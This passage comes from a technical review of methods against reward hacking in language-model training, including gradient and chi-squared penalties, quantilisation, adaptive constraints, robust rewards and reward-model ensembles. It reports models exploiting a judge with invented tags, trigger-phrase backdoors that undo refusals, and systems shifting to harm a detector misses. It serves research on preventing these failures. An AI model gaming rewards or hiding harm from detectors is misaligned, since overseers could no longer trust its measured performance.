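This is a lower limit on the error, so removing such pairs eliminates one source of error but doesn't guarantee accuracy. A proxy can be flat and still be wrong, as Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge. Their proof also assumes continuous outputs with normally distributed noise, whereas text is discrete. In mathematics, changing one digit can make a right answer wrong, so the true reward may not change gradually.

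A small gradient can also mean that a hack has already taken over. Suppose a policy has two outputs, A and B, and B has probability p and earns 1 more reward than A. The gradient with respect to the log-odds of B is p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 50% and close to zero at either end. If B is a hack, the gradient penalty therefore slows its rise while p is below 50% but speeds it up once p is above 50%. Ackermann and colleagues did not see flat but wrong maxima cause trouble in their experiments. When a model trained without the penalty began to exploit a judge, its gradient grew, as their argument implies.

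Computing the penalty's gradient exactly would be expensive, so they approximate it:

1. Sample a batch of answers and compute the gradient g of the training loss.
2. Move the parameters slightly, from φ to φ + εg, and compute the gradient g′ there using the same answers.
3. Return to φ and update the parameters with g + γ(g′ − g)/ε.

They set ε to 0.001 and moved only the transformer blocks, not the input and output layers. In one set-up, the extra step lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which hardly mattered because generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

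They tested the method on Qwen 2.5 models. The first three rows of the table give win rates against reference answers on AlpacaFarm, a set of everyday instructions, with a reward model supplying the reward. The other rows give accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Either a fixed rule or a 1.5-billion-parameter judge with access to the right answer checked the solutions. All figures are percentages.

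| Task and model size | Before | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, 0.5B | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| Instructions, 1.5B | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| Instructions, 3B | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| Mathematics, rule, 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Mathematics, rule, 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Mathematics, judge, 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
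| Mathematics, judge, 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

The gradient penalty did best in every row. Without a penalty, models learned to exploit the judge's errors with extra brackets and invented tags, and the larger model's accuracy fell to 1.9%. The KL penalty helped with the judge but not with the rule, which had less error to guard against.

The setup of the comparison somewhat favours the gradient penalty. In the mathematics experiment, the researchers did not tune the KL weight. In the instruction experiment, GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the preferences for the reward model and judged the results. The researchers repeated the instruction experiment on the 1.5-billion-parameter model with three different reward models, and the gradient penalty beat the KL penalty each time.

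The gradient penalty also kept a model improving on hard problems. On a harder mathematics dataset, MATH, the unpenalised model's accuracy on the hardest group of questions rose from 11.7% to 15.2% in 250 steps, then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000. With the gradient penalty, it rose to 15.4% and then 16.2%.

### Resetting the reference policy

Ackermann and colleagues also studied reference resets, which periodically make the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty. If every round of training reaches its optimum, the policy after k rounds is

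$$\pi_k(y)\propto\pi_{k-1}(y)\,e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}\propto\pi_{\rm ref}(y)\,e^{k\hat r(y)/\beta}.$$

So k rounds at weight β should give the same policy as one run at β/k. In the two-output example, if B starts at 1%, ten rounds at β = 1 raise it to 99.6%, as one run at β = 0.1 would.

In practice, the true reward was higher with resets. The researchers trained Pythia 1B on summaries and used a larger reward model to supply the true reward. After 1,200 steps, a run with β = 0.3 and a reset every 200 steps had a similar proxy reward to a run with β = 0.06 and no resets, but a clearly higher true reward. No fixed weight they tried did as well as resets. Keeping the original reference but lowering β each round, as the formula suggests, closed only part of the gap.

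Resets raised the win rate from 62.2% to 78.1% for this model, from 68.5% to 76.4% for Pythia 2.8B and from 54.1% to 70.2% for Qwen 2.5 0.5B. They made almost no difference for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which was already at 82.5%.

Ackermann and colleagues attribute the benefit to flatter maxima. In each round, the gradient rose at first, then fell after the proxy reward levelled off, and the reward model's error fell with it. The next round could then start where the reward model was more accurate. Longer rounds generally gave better results, which fits this account, but the experiments do not isolate flatness as the cause.

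Resets slow optimisation without capping it. The equivalent weight, β/k, keeps falling, so developers still need to decide when to stop.

### Chi-squared penalties

The chi-squared divergence depends on the square of the ratio between two policies' probabilities, not on its logarithm, so it penalises turning a very rare output into a common one much more heavily than KL does:

$$\chi^2=\sum_y\pi_{\rm ref}(y)\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y)}-1\right)^2.$$

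It also limits how much error a policy can exploit. If X is the error in the proxy reward, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[X]-\mathbb{E}_{\rm ref}[X]=\sum_y\pi_{\rm ref}(y)\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y)}-1\right)\big(X(y)-\mathbb{E}_{\rm ref}[X]\big)\le\sqrt{\chi^2\,\mathrm{Var}_{\rm ref}(X)}.$$

A small chi-squared divergence therefore limits the gain in expected error even when the errors are heavy-tailed, provided that their variance is finite.

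In the earlier power-law example, the probability of an error above t is t⁻³, which gives a variance of 0.75. Raising that probability to 10/t produces a chi-squared divergence of about 100t. As t goes from 10,000 to 1,000,000, the KL divergence falls from 0.02 to 0.0003 nats, but chi-squared rises from about one million to one hundred million. The change increases reward by about 15 at both values of t, which is less than the chi-squared penalty even with a weight of 0.0001.

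The protection fails if the variance is infinite. With a tail of t⁻¹·⁵, the same change has a chi-squared divergence of about 1 at t = 10,000 and 0.1 at t = 1,000,000, so the policy can again gain reward with ever smaller divergence. A chi-squared penalty also does little to preserve coverage. In the example with 41 methods for solving a problem, dropping the 40 rarer ones produces a divergence of only 0.67.

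With a penalty of (β/2)χ², the best policy raises the probability of an output linearly with its reward, not exponentially. The next table gives the true value of the best policy in the three-option example with either a KL or a chi-squared penalty added and the detector penalty's weight at 1.5.

| β | With KL penalty | With chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | −0.58 | 0.98 |
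| 0.01 | −1.00 | 0.84 |
| 0.001 | −1.00 | −0.60 |

Without the detector penalty, the true value would be about 0 at every β of 0.1 or less, so each negative figure shows that the penalty's effect has reversed. Chi-squared delays the reversal until β is much smaller but does not prevent it, because the detector still misses the rarer shortcut.

### Tests of chi-squared penalties

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) added a chi-squared penalty to DPO in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. They replaced the logarithm of the probability ratio with the ratio plus its logarithm, which is equivalent to using chi-squared and KL penalties together. The KL part stops any probability from reaching exactly zero. If rewards span a range R and the penalty has strength β, the best policy makes an output at most about 1 + R/β times as likely as before, compared with up to e^(R/β) times under KL alone.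 At R = 1 and β = 0.1, those limits are about 11 and 22,026.

With enough data, the method provably does nearly as well as any policy whose outputs the reference policy produces often enough. The proof assumes that the model can represent the best penalised policy for the true reward, and that people's choices follow that reward with random noise. It therefore covers errors from limited data, but not errors that arise because raters are consistently fooled.

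In the experiment, Pythia 1B wrote summaries and GPT-4o judged them. The table gives win rates in per cent, averaged over three runs. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| β | Epochs | Chi-squared method | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

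The chi-squared method held up much better, but it also declined by the fourth epoch at β = 0.05. Part of its advantage may come from a stronger penalty, since its policy stayed much closer to the reference at the same β. Huang and colleagues do not report results for DPO at a larger β, which would help show how much of the advantage comes from the penalty's strength.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use chi-squared to bound the true value directly. Suppose the proxy reward and the true reward have a correlation of ρ under the reference policy. Measure the gain in each, G_proxy and G_true, in standard deviations under that policy. Splitting the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and an uncorrelated remainder, then applying the inequality above to the remainder, gives

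$$G_{\rm true}\ge\frac1\rho\Big(G_{\rm proxy}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

If ρ is 0.9, chi-squared is 1 and the proxy has risen by 0.8 standard deviations, the true value must have risen by at least 0.40 standard deviations. If ρ is 0.5 instead, the bound is negative, so it doesn't guarantee any improvement. The bound also suggests a penalty weight of $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times the proxy's standard deviation, applied to the square root of chi-squared.

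For agents that act over many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues compare the states the two policies reach and the actions they take there, not just which action each policy chooses in a given state. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, giving slightly less insulin at each step barely changes the choice of action but eventually takes a patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. A chatbot that gives a single response has no later states, so the two comparisons are the same.

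The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty weight for each method. Higher is better within each row.

| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL, actions | Chi-squared, actions | KL, states and actions | Chi-squared, states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
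| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – | – |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

For glucose, the choice of what to compare mattered far more than the choice of divergence. For the chatbot, chi-squared was only slightly better than KL. To estimate how far apart the visited states were, the researchers had to train a second neural network to tell the two policies apart, so the penalty's accuracy depends on that network's.

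The 2026 experiments by Zhang and colleagues, described earlier, add some support, because penalties that grow faster with the probability ratio avoided a collapse that occurred under a KL penalty. But these studies do not show whether the effect of a chi-squared penalty can itself reverse. Huang and colleagues varied the length of training without an unpenalised run for comparison, while Laidlaw and colleagues included such runs but varied the penalty's weight rather than the length of training.

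### Quantilisation

Quantilisation limits selection by choosing at random among good outputs instead of taking the best. Jessica Taylor proposed it for agents whose goals leave out something people care about. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market with no regard for whether it causes a crash.

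A quantiliser ranks the outputs of a trusted distribution by proxy reward, then samples from the top fraction q. With q = 1 it simply imitates the trusted distribution, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximiser. No output becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution. If harm h(y) is never negative, then

$$\mathbb{E}_q[h]=\sum_y\pi_q(y)\,h(y)\le\frac1q\sum_y\pi_{\rm ref}(y)\,h(y).$$

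Expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times its level under the trusted distribution. If that level is 0.001, the limit is 0.01 at q = 0.1 but 1 at q = 0.001. The bound weakens as q shrinks because all the harmful outputs may lie in the top fraction, and a smaller q then makes each of them more likely. The bound holds however large the proxy's errors are.

In the three-option example, the detector penalty's effect is +0.98 at q = 0.1 and +0.80 at q = 0.01, and it reverses below q = 0.002. Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee. It draws n outputs from the trusted distribution and keeps one, so the expected harm of the output it keeps is at most n times the distribution's average. Ten samples therefore give the same bound as q = 0.1.

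A bound on harm does not guarantee benefit. Sampling from the top fraction q of outputs is the same as keeping only those above a reward threshold. The selection theorems of Kwa and colleagues show that heavy-tailed errors can bring the average true value back to its starting level as q shrinks.

The bound on harm is weaker for difficult tasks. If a sample from the trusted distribution solves a problem once in a million attempts, a quantiliser needs a q of about one in a million to solve it reliably, and the bound then allows a million times the usual harm. Applying the method separately to each step of a long task also weakens the bound, because the 1/q factors multiply. Ten steps at q = 0.5 can make a harmful sequence 1,024 times as likely, so the quantiliser has to choose among whole plans.

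According to a comment in Forethought's newsletter, training a quantiliser is an open problem. Developers can approximate one without training by sampling 1,000 outputs and picking one of the best 100 at random, but this requires generating 1,000 outputs for each answer.

### Assumptions and costs

| Method | What it assumes | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | a reliable held-out measure during training | any improvement after the stop |
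| Tuned selection | a scored sample that includes the rare failures | gains from a wider search |
| Gradient penalty | reward errors show up as sharp changes between similar outputs | accurate but sharp maxima |
| Reference resets | later rounds start where the proxy is more accurate | a fixed limit on drift, and extra training time |
| Chi-squared penalty | errors with finite variance under the reference policy | good outputs that the reference policy rarely produces |
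| Quantilisation | a trusted distribution with low average harm | reliable success on tasks that the trusted distribution rarely solves |

Early stopping and tuned selection use a measure of true value directly. The other methods can run without one, but developers still need one to choose γ, β, q or the number of resets.

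## Constraints, adaptive weights and corrected rewards

If a penalty has a fixed weight, a system can learn to earn enough proxy reward to outweigh it. Developers can set a limit on harm instead of penalising it, let the weight change during training, or correct the reward itself.

### How a system outgrows a fixed weight

Suppose a system chooses an amount of harm h between 0 and 1. The proxy reward for this harm is sh², where s is larger for systems that are better at exploiting the reward, and the penalty subtracts λh. The total, sh² − λh, curves upwards, so its maximum is always at one end of the range. As s rises past λ, the best choice jumps from no harm (h = 0) to full harm (h = 1). Above that threshold the penalty no longer affects the choice, because the system would also choose h = 1 without it.

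No value of λ gives h = 0.5. A constraint that h must not exceed 0.5 does so at every positive s.

A suitable weight exists if each additional unit of harm earns less reward than the last, but it depends on s. With a reward of s(h − h²/2) and a penalty of λh, the best choice is h = 1 − λ/s, so h = 0.5 requires λ = s/2. A weight of 1 therefore gives h = 0.5 at s = 2 but h = 0.9 at s = 10.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, prove the same kind of failure for a problem built from sines and cosines, where every penalty weight gives a solution that either breaks the limit or pushes the restricted quantity to zero. They recommend constraints only for non-negotiable requirements, and accept that a penalty may describe the problem better when a preference is soft and has no natural threshold.

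### Lagrange multipliers

The usual way to train under a constraint is to keep the penalty but let its weight respond to violations. The weight is then a *Lagrange multiplier*. For the limit h ≤ 0.5, each step changes it to

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\max\{0,\ \lambda_t+\eta\,(h_t-0.5)\},$$

where η is a step size. The weight rises while harm is above the limit and falls while harm is below it. In the example with diminishing returns, it settles at s/2 without anyone having to know s.

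The multiplier takes time to adjust. If s doubles from 2 to 4 because the system finds a better exploit, harm jumps from 0.5 to 0.75. With η = 0.01, the multiplier takes about 640 steps to bring harm down to 0.55. A larger η shortens this lag, but the multiplier may then overshoot because the policy also takes time to respond.

In the sh² example the multiplier never settles. It rises above s and harm drops to 0, then it falls below s and harm returns to 1. Harm averages 0.5 over training, exactly the limit, but a developer who stops training ends up with harm of either 0 or 1. Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, criticise earlier guarantees for their kind of problem because those guarantees cover only averages over training, in which violations at one time can cancel slack at another.

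Ramirez and colleagues stop the oscillation by damping it, which amounts to adding a squared term to the objective. The total in the example becomes

$$sh^2-\lambda(h-0.5)-\tfrac{c}{2}(h-0.5)^2,$$

which bends downwards only if the damping coefficient c is above 2s. With enough damping, their method found the right solution to their own example at every limit they tested. But a system can outgrow the damping too, since c = 5 is enough at s = 2 and too little at s = 3.

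Wolf and colleagues do without a multiplier. They penalise the square of the violation, with a fixed weight, and charge nothing below the limit. For agents that explore as widely as possible under a constraint, they prove that the final policy can be close to optimal with only a small violation. The weight still has to suit the problem, as the sh² example shows:

| s | Harm with a fixed penalty of 5h | With 20 times the squared violation | With a constraint |
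|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The squared penalty fails gradually, which gives developers a chance to notice.

### Finding a weight by trial

Ramirez and colleagues compared fixed penalty weights with an adaptive multiplier on a classification task in which the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%. They tried the same 20 numbers, spread over six orders of magnitude, as penalty weights and as step sizes for the multiplier. As weights, the 14 smallest left the average between about 50% and 54%, and the other six pushed it to 75% or more, overshooting the target. As step sizes, 15 of the 20 reached the target, and the five smallest failed only because the multiplier grew too slowly. Accuracy was 84% with the multiplier and 74% with the fixed weight that came closest to the target.

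They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a good fixed weight between 1 and 2.15, but each attempt requires a training run. In another of their experiments, where a network had to use only half its parameters, the search took seven runs. The multiplier made a single run about 5% slower in the first task and under 2% slower in the second.

Constraints also make developers' decisions easier to see. Raising a limit from 0.5 to 0.6 openly relaxes a requirement, while lowering a penalty weight may look like routine tuning. A multiplier that never stops growing is also a useful warning, because it often means the system cannot meet the constraint.

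Searching for a weight can also lead to over-regularisation. In *BSO: Safety Alignment Is Density Ratio Matching* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), the objective subtracts a fixed amount C from the reward of any unsafe answer. In theory, a larger C always makes the best policy safer. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B at eight values of C from 5 to 50 and measured both helpfulness and the share of harmless answers. The best balance between the two came at C = 30. At 40 and above, results were worse, and extra caution no longer made the answers more harmless.

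Nguyen and colleagues attribute the drop to a safety term that overwhelms the helpfulness signal in the preference data. This is plausible given their loss function. Raising C from 30 to 40 multiplies the initial weight of pairs with a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one by about 160,000, while the weight of pairs with equally safe answers stays the same. The sweep varied the penalty but not the optimisation pressure, so it is not evidence of a reversal.

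### Constraints on reward models

Developers training language models can also put the constraint on the proxy reward. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, using two proxy rewards. One measured how closely the words of a reply matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. They used an average of other measures of text quality and diversity to represent the true value.

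When they maximised either proxy alone, the true value rose and then fell. They call the turning point a *proxy point*. Because the two proxies are correlated, this point moved when they considered both together, so finding each proxy point separately gives the wrong targets.

They then reversed the usual roles of reward and penalty, keeping the policy as close as possible to the reference policy while requiring each proxy reward to reach its proxy point. Each proxy has a multiplier that rises while its score is too low. With an equality constraint, the multiplier can turn negative and push an excessive score back down. If the constraint sets only a minimum, the multiplier drops to zero once the policy has met it, and the score may drift past the proxy point as training improves the other proxy. Moskovitz and colleagues report better true value than with fixed weights. They also describe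 a version that searches for the proxy points during a single run.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, adapted this method to a single learned reward model. With only one reward, the best constrained policy is an ordinary KL-penalised policy of the form π_ref(y)e^(r̂(y)/β), with β chosen so that the average reward hits the target. This removes the need to guess β, but setting the target still requires some access to the true value to find where it peaks.

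### A constraint on the wrong quantity

Any error in a measurement carries over to a constraint based on it. If a detector misses 40% of harm, a limit of 0.5 on measured harm allows true harm of up to 0.83. In the three-option example, the penalty applies to an open shortcut but misses a rarer and worse one. Requiring a reading of zero leads to exactly the same choices as the penalty, so the constraint's effect reverses at the same point.

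An adaptive multiplier can make the problem worse than a fixed weight would. Under a fixed weight, the advantage of causing harm that the detector misses, rather than harm it catches, stays constant. A multiplier increases that advantage whenever the system pushes harder against the limit. Once the system has switched to undetected harm, the constraint appears satisfied and the multiplier falls, just as it would if the harm had stopped.

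Targets for the reward have a similar weakness. When reward errors are heavy-tailed, a policy that must reach a certain average score at the smallest KL distance will put a tiny probability on enormously overrated outputs, because this raises the score with the least KL. The policy then reaches the target but leaves the true value unchanged. This could not have happened with Moskovitz and colleagues' word-matching score, because it has an upper limit.

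Even a correct measurement may hold only for the training data. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a model can meet a limit in training and exceed it in use, though they point out that penalties have the same problem.

### Weights set by estimated risk

Adaptive weights need not come from a constraint. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, set the weight of a KL penalty by the estimated danger of each batch of training data. Their aim is to let people fine-tune a model for a new task without destroying its safety training. If s_t is the estimated risk, from 0 to 1, the loss is

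$$(1-\beta_t)\,L_{\rm task}+\beta_t\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref}),\qquad \beta_t=\beta_{\min}+(\beta_{\max}-\beta_{\min})\,s_t.$$

The risk estimate comes from either a probe or a judge. The probe reads the model's activations before the model writes anything. The judge, a language model with about 20 billion parameters, scores finished answers from 1 to 5.

In one experiment, Goel and colleagues trained five models on 300 harmful examples. In another, they planted a backdoor by training models to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase was present. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded afterwards.

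| Model and test | Before training | No penalty | Fixed regularisation | Adaptive weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmful data | 0.3 | 96.9 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, harmful data | 4.1 | 96.9 | 13.7 | 5.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trigger present | – | 91.7 | 21.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trigger present | – | 93.3 | 46.0 | 13.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trigger absent | 17.0 | 3.3 | 11.0 | 12.3 |

Adaptive weights protected against the backdoor much better than fixed regularisation did. However, the last row shows that the penalty left Qwen2.5-7B less safe on ordinary harmful requests than training without it. Half of the backdoor data consisted of refusals, and the unpenalised model learned from them to refuse such requests more often. The penalised models learned this less well, perhaps because the risk estimate was high for a harmful request even when the answer in the data was a refusal.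 Goel and colleagues did not test whether this changes with longer training.

The method depends on a trustworthy risk signal. The probe reads the frozen reference model, so training cannot change its readings, but people who choose the data can still look for harmful examples that it misses. Goel and colleagues prove, under simplified assumptions, that the damage from a poor signal is at most proportional to its average error. But if 100 harmful examples among 10,000 get a risk of 0 instead of 1, the average error is only 0.01, even though those examples get the weakest penalty. Goel and colleagues cite earlier research in which 10 to 100 harmful examples were enough to break a model's safety training.

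### Pass@k as adaptive regularisation

Some objectives adapt the weight without any risk estimate. Training for pass@k rewards a model if at least one of k attempts succeeds. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, prove that, for right-or-wrong answers, this leads to the same best policy as ordinary training with a different KL weight for each problem:

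$$\beta_{\rm eff}=\frac{\beta}{k\,(1-p^*)^{k-1}},$$

where p* is the best policy's success rate on the problem. The denominator is the slope of pass@k, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which flattens as success becomes likely. At k = 4, the effective weight is 250β on a problem that the best policy solves 90% of the time, 2β at 50%, and 0.34β at 10%.

The best success rates at β = 0.1 show what this does:

| Reference policy's success rate | Ordinary training | Pass@4 training |
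|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.995% | 72% |
| 1% | 99.6% | 51% |

Ordinary training makes the model nearly certain to solve both problems. Pass@4 training leaves the easy problem much closer to the reference policy, because four attempts at a 72% success rate already succeed more than 99% of the time. This counteracts *sharpening*, in which training concentrates probability on solutions the model already finds easily, but it also lowers accuracy on a single attempt.

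Developers can get the same effect with ordinary algorithms by estimating each problem's success rate before training and using it to set the problem's weight. In experiments on mathematics and code, Matrenok and colleagues generated far fewer answers this way and still matched a method that needs several per problem.

This approach relies on an accurate success rate. If a checker accepts a cheat on a hard problem, it counts the cheat as a success, and the cheat gets the weaker regularisation meant for rare correct solutions. Lyu and colleagues saw models exploit a judge only on problems that the original model rarely solved, so relaxing the penalty on hard problems suits tasks with reliable checks better than tasks scored by a judge.

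### Robust rewards

A KL penalty leaves the proxy reward unchanged, however well its weight adapts. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) propose correcting the reward in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They argue that a KL penalty limits the damage by limiting how far the policy can move, but the policy still maximises the same flawed score within those limits.

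The standard robust approach assumes that the true rewards may differ from the proxy by up to a set amount, and picks the policy with the highest worst-case reward. Wang, Liu and Blanchet instead minimise the worst-case *regret*, which is how much less reward a policy gets than the best policy would get under the same true rewards. Suppose three answers have proxy rewards of 1.0, 0.8 and 0, and the true rewards may differ from these by 2 in total.

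| Method | Answer scored 1.0 | Scored 0.8 | Scored 0 | Average reward if the proxy is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the proxy | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Best worst-case reward | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.60 |
| Smallest worst-case regret | 53% | 43% | 3% | 0.88 |

The worst-case-reward policy spreads its probability evenly, regardless of the proxy's ranking. The regret policy also spreads its probability, but mostly over the two answers that the proxy rates highly.

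In training, the method adds a bonus to sampled answers. In the best-performing version, the budget grows with the policy's KL distance from its starting point. Wang, Liu and Blanchet tested the method on a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Their proxy agreed with a separate "gold" reward model on 85.7% of pairs. The table gives each method's highest gold reward and the proxy reward at that point, both as gains over the starting model and averaged over five runs.

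| Method | Peak gold reward | Proxy reward at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case regret | 1.43 | 2.53 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| Ensemble with uncertainty penalty | 1.00 | 2.66 |
| Dai and colleagues' behaviour-supported method | 0.96 | 2.83 |
| Ensemble average | 0.94 | 2.55 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 | 2.55 |

The regret method did best, while the standard robust method did worse than no correction. The differences between the methods were much smaller when the proxy agreed with the gold model on 95.2% of pairs.

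These results are stronger evidence for the correction than for the argument about KL, because none of the main runs used a KL penalty on the policy. The researchers also used the gold model to train the proxy, calibrate the budget and tune the regret method's settings. Developers without such a model would have to guess the budget. Even with the correction, training still has to stop before the policy moves too far from the initial one, because every method could deteriorate after that point.

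Wang, Liu and Blanchet prove that minimising regret does at least as well as maximising the worst-case reward if the proxy ranks all answers correctly. But in that case, maximising the proxy does best. The proof does not cover the most important case, reward hacking, which arises when a bad answer ranks near the top. The regret method gives such an answer a large share of the probability, such as the 53% in the example.

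### Ensembles and uncertainty penalties

An ensemble replaces one reward model with several, in the hope that they make different mistakes. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) studies this in Gao and colleagues' gold-model set-up. Three common ways to combine the scores are taking their average, taking their minimum, and subtracting a multiple of their variance from the average. The last is an uncertainty penalty, because the variance is large when the models disagree.

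Suppose all five models give an honest answer a score of 1. One hack fools a single model, which gives it 4 while the others give it 0.5. Another hack fools all five, and each gives it 2.

| Combined score | Honest answer | Hack that fools one model | Hack that fools all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Minimum | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Average minus variance | 1.0 | −0.76 | 2.0 |

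The average still ranks the first hack above the honest answer. The minimum and the uncertainty penalty both rank it below, but no method ranks the second hack below the honest answer. A larger uncertainty penalty would not help, because the models all give the second hack the same score, so the variance is zero.

Models that learn from the same data are likely to share mistakes. In Wang, Liu and Blanchet's comparison, the five ensemble members had different architectures but trained on the same labelled pairs. The uncertainty penalty raised the peak gold reward only from 0.94 to 1.00, and both ensembles did worse than PPO and GRPO with a single proxy. However, the members were small language models and the single proxy was a larger one, so this is not a clean test of ensembles. The researchers also cite a 2024 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues, which found that ensembles reduce reward hacking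 but do not eliminate it.

An uncertainty penalty can reverse like a detector-based penalty if the ensemble members disagree about an open shortcut but all score a rarer, more harmful one too highly. Training the members on different data and labels makes shared errors less likely, but their agreement does not prove that an answer is good.
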